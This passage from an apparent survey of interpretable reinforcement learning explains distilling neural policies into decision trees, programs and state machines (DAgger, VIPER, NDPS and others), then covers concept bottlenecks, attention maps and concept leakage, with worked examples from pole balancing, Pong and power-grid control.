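The remedy by Ross and colleagues is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It begins with behaviour cloning, then lets the student control the episodes while the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, fits a new student to the combined set, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the student that does best in validation.

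On the pole task, the first student lets the pole lean to eight degrees, and the teacher labels that state "push right", so the next student has data for it. In the kart game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method that mixed many policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

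DAgger suits neural teachers particularly well because a network can label thousands of states in moments, while a human expert would have to label them without controlling the game.

Its theoretical guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error in states that the students visit and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the earlier example, if the teacher can always recover from a wrong push while adding at most 2 to the total cost, uTε is 2 × 500 × 0.001 = 1. But if one wrong push can make the pole unrecoverable, u may be as large as 500, which makes uTε 250, the same as the earlier bound.

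Another option, which needs only one round of data collection, is to add noise to the teacher's actions while recording. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) did this with a pole-balancing teacher, using random noise so that the records included recoveries from near-falls. However, the noise may not produce the states that a particular student's mistakes would lead to.

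### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. In many states, though, the choice of action hardly matters, and a small tree can't afford to spend leaves on them. VIPER, the method Bastani and colleagues introduced, uses the teacher's Q-function to find the states that matter. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and let the teacher act first.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes.
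3. Label every state it visits with the teacher's action, and add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a).
5. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, and make it the current policy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 N times, then return the best of the N trees.

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the expected return after the worst action there, if the teacher chooses every later action. The weight is therefore the most expected return that one wrong action can lose.

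Suppose the pole is nearly vertical and still, and the Q-values of the two pushes are 10.0 and 9.9. The state's weight is their difference, 0.1. In another state, the pole is about to pass the limit, and one push saves it while the other ends the episode. The Q-values are 10.0 and 0, so the weight is 10. If the dataset contains each state once, VIPER picks the second state about 99% of the time (10 / 10.1). Even if the calm state is a thousand times more common, the critical state makes up about 9% of the new training set, compared with 0.1% without weighting.

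The weighting is based on a proof by Bastani and colleagues that a student's shortfall in return equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, student's action) over the states the student visits. VIPER replaces the Q-value of the student's action with that of the worst action, which gives an upper limit on the loss and lets a standard tree algorithm train the student. With two actions this changes nothing, since any wrong action is also the worst one, but with three it can overstate the loss. If the Q-values are 10.0, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, even if the tree only confuses the first two actions and loses 0.1.

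Some teachers have no Q-function because they were trained with a policy gradient method. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each action instead. If the teacher chooses between two pushes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is 0.4. The weight then reflects the teacher's confidence, which is a good measure of how much the choice matters only if the teacher is unsure exactly where the choice doesn't matter.

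The guarantees for DAgger and for the weighted version also don't cover decision trees, because they assume a convex loss, which trees don't have. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

### What VIPER achieved in 2018

The best-known result was on the Atari game Pong. The teacher was a deep Q-network that played from images and always won by the maximum of 21 points. The student instead received a short list of quantities, such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity. With 80 rounds of ten episodes each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21. The table shows the smallest tree that VIPER and unweighted DAgger each produced for a given score.

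| Score in Pong | VIPER (nodes) | DAgger (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes is too large to read in one sitting, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could verify. For five states in Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, the neural network verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

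Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the verifier found a case where the ball starts near the edge, the paddle oscillates, and the ball may get past. They found that either adding a test at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle was enough for the proof to succeed. The network didn't have this fault, but nobody could rule out others.

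On the pole task, a tree with one test and two leaves achieved the full return of 200 while moving the cart to the right. For another version of the task, the researchers wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles at the vertical instead of merely staying up. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, so they replaced the network with a classical controller that had stability guarantees and extracted a new tree from that. Using a close approximation of the physics, they proved that the new tree was stable in a small region around the vertical.

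VIPER has become the standard baseline for tree policies, although Vos and Verwer's exact solver found much better trees of the same depth on some small problems.

### Programs, other kinds of tree, and state machines

The student can be a program instead of an ordinary decision tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) fitted programs to a neural teacher that drives a simulated racing car. Their algorithm, NDPS (neurally directed program search), starts from a sketch, a grammar that limits the program's form. For racing, the sketch allowed if-else statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that react to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change.

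NDPS searches programs similar to the current one, tunes their numerical parameters with Bayesian optimisation, and moves to the one whose outputs are closest to the teacher's. It also drives the car with the current program and records what action the teacher would take in the situations that arise. The search ends when the program's own reward stops improving. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes NDPS as imitation learning through DAgger, but Verma and colleagues themselves stress that it differs from imitation learning because the teacher only guides a search for the program with the highest reward.

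One resulting program controls the accelerator using only two of the 29 available sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise. The table shows lap times on two tracks, with and without parts of the method.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 1:50 |
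| NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program search with no teacher | 2:07 | No finisher |
| NDPS without the student's own states | No finisher | No finisher |

"No finisher" means that twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete the race. Behaviour cloning, in the last row, did worse than using no teacher. The programs were slower than the network, but they steered more smoothly and finished on all four unfamiliar tracks the researchers tried, while the network crashed on all of them. The sketch accounts for some of the programs' success, because it gave them PID control, which engineers built in and the network lacked.

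Another option is to copy the teacher's Q-values as well as its actions. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, fitted one regression tree per action, with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a single number. The algorithm records the teacher's behaviour and updates the formulas as data arrives. Where a formula stops improving, the algorithm splits the leaf so that the Q-values within each part vary as little as possible.

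Suppose both trees for the pole task have a leaf for small angles, with these formulas:

Q(push right) = 80 + 120 × angle + 60 × angular velocity

Q(push left) = 80 − 120 × angle − 60 × angular velocity

Pushing right is better whenever 240 × angle + 120 × angular velocity > 0. Dividing by 240 gives the linear pole policy, angle + 0.5 × angular velocity > 0. The formulas also show how much better one action is than another, which a policy alone does not. However, the reader has to compare several trees to predict one action.

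MoËT (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) handles slanted boundaries by combining several trees. A gating function computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each tree and turns these sums into probabilities. In the more readable version, the policy uses only the most probable tree. Training alternates between refitting each tree, with more weight on the examples for which it is currently responsible, and adjusting the gate to suit the new trees.

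Vasic and colleagues illustrate MoËT with a square grid that has exits on the left and the right. The best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's single tree has to approximate the diagonal with steps, so it needed 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. MoËT needed one gate and two single-leaf trees at every size. On the 5 × 5 grid, the gate's boundary was 1.06x + 1.11y = 4. At x = 1 and y = 2, the sum is 3.28, which is below 4, so the agent goes left. They also report higher returns for MoËT than for VIPER on five standard tasks. With many inputs, however, the gate becomes a long weighted sum that the reader has to understand before looking at any tree.

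All these students choose an action from the current inputs or a short stretch of recent ones, but some tasks need a longer memory. Neural policies for such tasks are often recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from one step to the next. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts such networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a limited number of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

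Koul and colleagues compressed the network's memory through a narrow layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1, and did the same for its observations. Eight units allow 3⁸ = 6,561 possible codes, but only some occur in practice. If the compressed network behaved differently from the original, they trained it further to match the original's action probabilities more closely. They then ran the compressed network, listed every transition, and merged states and observations that had the same effect.

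For Pong, the researchers obtained a perfect policy with three memory states and ten observations, so its table has at most 30 entries. The machines also showed how agents used their memory. In some Atari games the agent reacted only to the current image, and in others it ignored the images and played a fixed sequence of moves. The researchers couldn't train good machines for Atari games from scratch, so they needed the teacher.

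The table is short, but a neural network still assigns each image to one of the ten observations, and a person has to work out what each observation means. Qian and colleagues' MsPacman tree has the same weakness. This weakness matters less for verification, and *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the conversion to build verifiable finite-state controllers from recurrent networks.

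### Distillation in 2026

Recent studies, which usually call the conversion "distillation", show more clearly where it works. The pruning study by Ringer and Tokic distilled ten public neural policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table gives average returns for eight of the ten.

| Task | Neural teacher | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
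| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees nearly matched their teachers on the small tasks but lost about half of the return on the two running robots. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for these robots. Consistent with this, Bastani and colleagues' earlier tree for the half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes and kept 96% of its teacher's return. However, that teacher scored only 4,189, and a slower run may be easier to copy. Even if larger trees do perform better, a person cannot read one with thousands of nodes.

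Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Some tests can be removed without changing the policy because both branches end in the same action. Their most successful method also counts how often the agent visits each node and tries deleting the least-visited ones. After each deletion, it runs the policy again and undoes the change if the return has fallen too far. This check is necessary because a rarely used branch may still keep the agent from crashing. VIPER instead uses weights to protect rare but critical states while fitting the tree.

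Pruning mainly makes the tree smaller. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, it cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the return fell from 237 to 206, which is 78% of the teacher's. The return did not fall steadily, and at 117 leaves it was only 149. Some of these differences may be chance, because the return varied widely between episodes at every size, with a spread of roughly 90 to 170.

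Pruning a tree rarely recovers the return lost in converting the neural policy. It sometimes raised the return on Acrobot, perhaps by removing branches that had fitted noise in the data. But if the HalfCheetah tree is already too small to imitate the neural policy well, pruning can't help.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network trained with PPO into a decision tree with 100 leaves, and the tree performed better than the network. Each had to prevent overloads in a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations by switching connections. They trained the tree only on stressed states, in which at least one line was carrying more than 85% of its limit. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, yet its average reward was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network. It kept the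 grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, while the network did so in 37.

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several explanations for why the tree outperformed its teacher. The teacher network had not fully converged and chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always took the same action in the same state. If randomness was the main problem, it would be simpler to make the network always take its most probable action. The task also suits a small tree because the teacher relied heavily on two of the 219 possible actions. The result shows that a student can beat a mediocre teacher, but it doesn't suggest that trees control grids better than well-trained networks.

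*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports far larger trees, with about 1,800 tests each, extracted from teams of five to seven drones. The trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of states, but this required 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the raw observations, agreement was only 78.2%. Each test has a clear meaning, but instead of reading the trees themselves, the researchers used a computer to check them against 18 requirements. The trees met 16, including all five on safety.

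Teams pose an additional problem when the trees must be small. Running VIPER separately for each agent assumes that its teammates will act like their neural teachers, but the teammates are also converted into trees, which make their own mistakes. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore grows all the agents' trees together, one level at a time. When choosing a new test for one agent's tree, the algorithm predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and drops training examples that too few of them would get right. With trees limited to a depth of 6, these teams coordinated better than teams whose trees were grown separately.

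### Replacing the teacher or explaining it

Because the grid tree is meant to replace the network, it should be judged by its reward rather than by its 78.3% agreement with the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a random forest, a group of 100 trees that vote. It agreed with the teacher in only 63.3% of states, but its average reward was practically the same as the single tree's.

The grid tree would be a poor explanation of the network. It would give the wrong action in more than a fifth of the test states. The network's decisions depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mainly on which connections were already in place. An engineer who studied the tree would therefore misunderstand why the network acted as it did.

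High fidelity doesn't guarantee a high return. Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which the agent moves along a row of states. The teacher walks left and takes an exit just before the end, which gives the full reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the exit, so it misses the exit and gets no reward. Another student always goes right and has much lower fidelity, because it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it finds a second exit that gives nearly as much reward as the first.

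Liu and colleagues also found in experiments that students with approximately the right Q-values didn't necessarily play well, although perfect fidelity would mean identical play. They attribute this to a conflict between matching the network across many states and matching it in the few that matter most. VIPER deliberately favours the states that matter most, which is right when the student will replace the network but less clearly so when it is meant to explain the network, since the reader may want to know what the network does in ordinary states.

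Researchers choose their measures according to how they will use the readable policy. Milani and colleagues judged their trees by performance because they intended to deploy the trees instead of the networks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logic rules that only describe an agent, so one of its main measures is how well the rules match what the agent does.

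A verified tree may replace the network or only approximate it. Bastani and colleagues verified a tree that would itself play the game, so the proof applied directly. In Farooq and Iqbal's project, the networks still fly the drones and the trees are approximations. At 97.9% fidelity, a drone would depart from its tree about four times in a 200-step episode, and any of these departures could cause a collision. The researchers therefore also simulated the original networks and found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good statistical evidence that the networks are safe in that simulation, but not a proof.

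Return can also miss something that matters in a replacement. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as its teacher did. Their tree had a depth of 7 and used an extra input, the angle plus a multiple of the angular velocity, which is the score in the linear pole policy. But the teacher varied its force smoothly, and the tree jumped between fixed levels and kept reversing direction, which would wear out a real motor. (They report that the pole swung about 0.5 radians to either side, which can't be right, because their episodes end at 0.21.)

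### Teachers that are hard to copy

A more basic objection to the indirect route is that ordinary training rewards a teacher only for its return, not for being easy to copy. Two networks may both balance the pole for 500 steps and earn the same return, even if one has a straight boundary between "left" and "right" and the other has a ragged one. Copying the second takes a much larger tree.

VIPER handles some of this, since it gives little weight to states where either push will do, but it fails when the teacher's whole strategy is too complicated for the student. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a shortcut worth 10, which takes a dozen precise turns between holes, or by a longer route worth 9, which takes one simple rule. The teacher takes the shortcut. A small tree can't represent all the turns, so it should take the longer route. But the teacher labels the starting point "shortcut",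 and the student sets off along a path on which it will fall. Letting the student act and labelling the states it reaches doesn't fix this, because the labels still come from a teacher that can manage the turns. The example illustrates Xiong and colleagues' warning that the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best unrestricted policy.

The designer can choose the teacher with the student in mind, as Bastani and colleagues did when they needed a stable tree. Farooq and Iqbal found that the network's design also affects how well a tree can copy it. The trees' fidelity was 12 to 14 percentage points higher when the drones exchanged messages from a fixed list of codes than when they exchanged continuous signals.

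The other reply is to change how the teacher learns. Tree regularisation, for example, penalises a network during training if a small tree can't imitate it. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead alternates between the two steps of the indirect route. It improves a policy that may include a neural network, then fits a program to the result by imitation. The next round starts from that program, which keeps the teacher close to something the student can express.

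These replies weaken the objection, but they also lose part of the indirect route's appeal, which was that any trained network could serve as the teacher. Someone with only a finished network can still choose among candidate students by their own return, as NDPS and VIPER do. In the shortcut example, this helps only if at least one candidate happens to go the long way round.

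## What does structure built into a network make readable?

A neural network with an architectural inductive bias still controls the agent, but its designer decides in advance how information flows through it. A reader then knows something about the computation before training starts, such as which inputs can affect which outputs. A reader learns nothing more from some designs, but in others every quantity that the action depends on has a name.

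### Networks shaped like the robot's body

An ordinary policy network for a walking robot takes all the sensor readings as one long list. Wang, Liao and colleagues, in *NerveNet*, arranged the network as a graph of the robot's body instead. As *Snowflake* (2021) describes the design, the nodes stand for joints and the edges for the body parts that connect them. The network chooses an action as follows:

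1. An encoder turns each joint's readings into a list of numbers, the joint's hidden state.
2. Neighbouring joints exchange messages and update their hidden states. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A decoder turns each joint's final hidden state into a single number, which sets the average action for that joint.

A two-node version for the pole task would have one node for the cart and one for the pole. If the pole's message to the cart is a single number, a reader knows the push depends on the pole only through that number. The number might be angle + 0.5 × angular velocity, or something nobody has a word for. On a larger body, the number of message-passing rounds also limits how far information can travel. After two rounds, a joint's action can't depend on a joint three links away, but with enough rounds to cross the body, this limit disappears.

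NerveNet's main benefit was transfer to new robot bodies. It roughly matched ordinary networks on standard simulated robots, but when Wang and colleagues moved policies between centipede robots of different sizes without retraining, only the robots controlled by NerveNet could still walk.

They also found that the centipedes walked in a regular cycle, partly by compressing the hidden states to one or two dimensions and plotting them over time. The plots rose and fell periodically, with a delay between neighbouring legs. The graph helped because every leg had its own hidden state to plot, but the researchers still had to work out what the states meant after training, as with any other network.

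The body graph isn't necessary for a high return either. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) notes that Amorpheus, a later network that doesn't use the robot's body structure, outperformed NerveNet.

### Wiring that imitates logic

Jiang and Luo's method for learning logic rules gives each candidate rule its own weight, which becomes expensive as the list of candidates grows. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, did away with the list. Their network stores every property and relation as a table of values between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each layer computes new tables from the previous ones. It uses these operations:

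- Reduction removes one object from a relation. Taking the largest value in a row or column corresponds to "there is some object such that", and taking the smallest corresponds to "for all objects".
- Expansion copies a property into a larger table, so that the network can combine it with a relation between two objects.
- A small neural network combines the values for each object or group of objects. It uses the same weights for all of them.

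Suppose block a is on b, b is on c, and c is on the ground. Reduction takes the relation "y is on x" and finds the largest value for each x, which is 0 for a and 1 for b, c and the ground. A small network can then output a value near 1 for any object that has nothing on it and isn't the ground, which here is only a. This output means "can be moved", and the next layer could combine it with "can have something placed on it" to find the legal moves.

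The number of weights in a Neural Logic Machine doesn't depend on the number of objects. Dong and colleagues trained the network on problems with up to 12 blocks, and it solved every test problem with 50 blocks, in 84 moves on average. The rule-learning method that Jiang and Luo had adapted couldn't handle this version of the task. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of relations it may use, while a Neural Logic Machine's grows with the square of that number.

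A reader can learn some of the policy's limits from the wiring. The number of layers limits how many steps of deduction it can make, and the largest table limits how many objects a rule can mention. But the small networks' outputs have no labels, so nobody would know which table in a trained machine meant "can be moved", or whether any did. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rules are only implicit in the weights. They describe the machine's sorting procedures as selection sort or bubble sort, but illustrate this with videos of its behaviour rather than with rules.

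In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) kept the wiring and replaced the small networks with modules that compute a soft "and" or a soft "or". An "and" module multiplies two weighted averages of the available relations. If the first average puts all its weight on "has nothing on it" and the second on "is not the ground", the module is exactly the rule for movable blocks.

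During training the weights are usually less clear-cut. If the first average puts 0.8 on "has nothing on it" and 0.2 on "is not the ground", block b gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 instead of 0. Zimmer and colleagues therefore use special training techniques to reach a solution that can be read as a logic program. They report higher success rates than other interpretable methods, with less time and memory. So Neural Logic Machines were unreadable because of their small networks, not their wiring.

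### What attention shows about a decision

Attention mechanisms give different weights to different parts of the input. Glanois and colleagues discuss two kinds for agents that play from images. Mott and co-authors' agent uses soft attention, which gives every location in the image a weight and passes a weighted sum to the controller. The weights can be drawn as a map of where the agent looks, and Mott and co-authors argue that the mechanism also shows what the agent looks for. Tang and co-authors' agent selects a few patches of the image and passes only those to the controller.

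Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain decisions, and much of the evidence comes from language models. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that the weights in several text models often correlated poorly with other measures of each word's importance. They could also substitute very different weights with almost no change in the model's output, which suggests that the original weights were not the only possible explanation for it.

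The same year, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had constructed the substitute weights separately for each example, without requiring a trained model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to use different weights, then tested both sets of weights in a simpler model. The original weights were more useful there, which suggests that they reflected something real about which words mattered.

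A game-playing agent's attention map can mislead because a location's effect depends on its feature values as well as its attention weight. Suppose an agent playing Pong gives the ball a weight of 0.9 and the opponent's paddle a weight of 0.1. If the network's features have a value of 0.1 at the ball and 5 at the paddle, the ball contributes 0.09 to the sum and the paddle contributes 0.5. The map highlights the ball, but the paddle has more than five times the effect. In Mott and co-authors' agent, the features at one location can also contain information from elsewhere, because a recurrent convolutional network mixes neighbouring locations and carries over information from earlier frames before the agent applies attention.

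Selecting patches gives a firmer guarantee, since the controller can't use the content of a patch it never receives. But the selection step has access to the whole image, so a discarded patch can still influence the action by changing which others are selected. In both designs, the controller is a recurrent neural network that nobody can read, which fits the survey's label for them, "partly decomposable".

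### Concept bottlenecks

In a network with a concept bottleneck, one part maps the observation to a set of named concepts that people have defined, and a second part chooses the action from these concepts alone.

For the pole task, the first part could be a large network that takes a camera image and outputs an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of −0.2. The second part could be the linear policy, which pushes left in this state. A reader can't follow how the network found the angle but can check the angle against the image. If the network gets the sign of the angular velocity wrong, the score becomes 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 and the policy pushes right. The reader can trace the bad push to that concept and correct its value, which the literature calls an intervention.

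Most concept bottleneck models classify images using properties of single objects. Agents often need relations between objects as well. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) introduced successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which choose an action in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
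2. A relation extractor applies fixed functions to this list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses the action from the resulting values. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree.

In one state of a skiing game, for example, the tree turns right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Without step 2, the tree versions did worse on six of nine Atari games, while versions that kept the neural action selector did noticeably worse on only one. The tree needs step 2 because it tests one value at a time, so unlike a network, it can't work out a distance from two positions.

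SCoBots scored at least about as well as ordinary deep agents on all nine games, and slightly better on five. But the researchers had helped SCoBots by removing concepts they considered unimportant and adding rewards in some games. In the skiing game, SCoBots matched human players only with these extra rewards. Without them, SCoBots did worse than random play, as did the deep agents. The list of objects came from the game's memory instead of from images, so the comparison didn't test step 1.

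### What the Pong agents had learned

The trees revealed a previously unnoticed problem in Pong. An agent trained without human guidance moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

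Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it in the game. This would hardly affect a player who watches the ball, but the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents all fell to about the level of random play, so the deep agents must have relied on the opponent too. Heat maps of the deep agents had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. These maps show importance rather than attention weights, but like attention weights, they don't show how the agent uses the objects they highlight.

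The researchers fixed this simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects, and agents trained without it could play both versions of the game. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey. Inspection showed that agents instead stayed on the bottom floor to punch monkeys, which earns more points. An extra reward for getting closer to the joey led the agents to complete the level.

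Deleting an object is easy when the concepts are a list of objects. The list is less useful in a maze game such as MsPacman, where the agent also needs to know which paths are open. Delfosse and colleagues leave concepts such as open paths to future work.

### Learning to detect the objects

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) presents SCoBots that take images as input. Their object detector learned without labelled examples, and their final action selector was a set of if-then rules extracted from a neural network. The table shows average scores over five episodes, using the settings that worked best for the complete system in each game. The highest possible score in Pong is 21.

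| Source of objects | Action selector | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned detector | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None (plays directly from images) | Neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the complete system scored within two points of the ordinary agent. In Boxing, the detector was the main problem, and its errors also made it harder to replace the network with rules. That replacement lowered the score by 1.8 points when the objects came from the game's memory and by 13.2 points when they came from the detector. The system was also sensitive to its settings. The rules for Pong scored −7.6 with the full set of concepts instead of a reduced one.

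An agent may not need perfect object detection if it trains with the errors. Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of objects at random and shifted the positions of the rest by a few pixels. Agents with a neural action selector learned about as well as they did without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. However, the mistakes of real detectors are less random. In the skiing game, Grandien and colleagues' detector often mistook trees for the player.

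### Which concepts should the agent use?

In most of this work, people choose the concepts by trial and error. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automated the choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their principle is that a concept matters if, without it, the agent would confuse states that need different actions.

They illustrate this with four positions in a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 per step at positions 1 and 3 and nothing at positions 2 and 4. Suppose it may use only one concept. If the concept is "the position is even", the agent can stay on odd positions and leave even ones. With γ = 0.9, its return averages 9.5 over the four starting positions, the best possible.

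If the concept is "the position is divisible by 3", positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same to the agent. Its best policy is to keep moving until it reaches position 3, so it leaves position 1 even though it earns a reward there. The average return drops to 9.1.

Raman and colleagues measure the confusion with a number ε. For any two states with the same concept values, they compare the Q-values of each action, and ε is the largest difference they find. The return lost is then at most

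2ε / (1 − γ)²

For "even", ε is 0, so the bound is also 0, which is correct because nothing is lost. For "divisible by 3", staying is worth 10 at position 1 but 8.1 at position 2, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 380. No policy can collect more than 10 in this task, so a bound of 380 gives no information about the actual loss. The bound is useful mainly as a reason to prefer concepts with a small ε.

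Raman and colleagues' algorithm starts with the Q-values of a trained agent and a list of candidate concepts written by people or a language model. It selects a fixed number of concepts so that states with the same description have Q-values as similar as possible. They report that it recovered sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand, and matched or exceeded the performance of those sets.

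The method can't add a concept that is missing from the list, and it evaluates the candidates only on the task the agent trained on. In Pong, the opponent's paddle separates states almost as well as the ball does, so there is no reason to expect the algorithm to exclude it.

### Concepts without names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) used a clustering algorithm to define the concepts. Pravetz trained a network to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, recorded its internal features for many positions, and grouped these features into 64 clusters. A new policy then received only the number of the current position's cluster, so it could be printed as a table with 64 rows, each giving a probability for every move.

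The restriction didn't reduce performance. The best agent won 99.1% of its games against the Go program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original network. Pravetz then tested the clusters in two ways:

- Overriding: in 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the cluster number with each of five others. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases.
- Ablation: whenever a certain cluster came up, the agent played a random legal move. Without cluster 47, which came up in 33.0% of positions, the win rate fell from 100% to 90.6%. Without cluster 16, which came up in only 15.4%, it fell to 51.8%.

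Pravetz concludes that the clusters cause the agent's choices, which had to be true because the policy has no other input. The 69.4% figure measures how often different rows of the table lead to different moves. The ablation is more informative because it shows that a cluster's frequency is a poor guide to its importance.

The high win rates are weaker evidence that the clusters capture Go strategy. In another of Pravetz's experiments, a faulty mapping between two agents' clusters made the policy ignore the board completely, and it still won 97.2% of its games. Clustering from different random starting points also produced different groupings, with an average agreement of 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is what chance would give. On the Atari game Breakout, the same procedure produced agents no better than random.

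A reader can look up the move for cluster 16 but can't say why it is a good one, because nobody knows what the cluster stands for. Methods for teams of agents can have the same limitation. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each agent computes a small set of learned concepts and weights them by attention. The weights indicate how much each concept contributes, but people have to work out afterwards what each concept represents.

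### Information leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a concept unit can contain more information than its name suggests. The usual training objective requires the concept to be predictable from its unit, but it doesn't prevent the unit from carrying other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole input.

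Suppose a pole-balancing network has a unit for "the pole leans right", where any value above 0.5 means yes. The unit might output 0.81 when the cart is left of centre and 0.83 when it is right of centre. A reader would see "yes" both times, but the part of the network that chooses the action could use the difference to keep the cart on the track. This also makes interventions unreliable, because setting the unit to 0.83 to correct a wrong answer about the lean would also change the policy's input as if the cart were right of centre.

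Training can encourage such leakage. If the only concepts are "leans right" and "swings right", they don't determine the best push when the pole leans right and swings left, because that depends on how far it leans and how fast it swings. A network that also encodes the angle and speed in its two units will collect a higher return than one that doesn't.

Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that makes each unit predictable from its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the term penalises the squared distance from a target of +3 for yes and −3 for no. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which would hide a difference as small as the one between 0.81 and 0.83. An older and simpler fix is to pass on only a yes or a no.

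These repairs make the names more trustworthy, but the policy can then use only the named concepts. If they are insufficient, the return falls because the hidden information no longer makes up for what they lack. The proposal is for supervised models, so we don't know how much return a policy would lose.

SCoBots are less exposed to this kind of leakage because they compute relations with fixed functions that the action selector can't adjust. In Pong, though, the opponent's paddle position was accurate and correctly named, and it still carried information about where the ball was. The two positions are correlated in the game itself, so no change to the network could prevent this.

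### Does a bottleneck make a model more robust?

Earlier studies of image classifiers disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks, which reduce an image to a few meaningful concepts, help a model ignore irrelevant changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared ordinary classifiers with concept bottlenecks on generated images. They changed the images either by adding noise to the generator's input or by switching individual concepts on and off.

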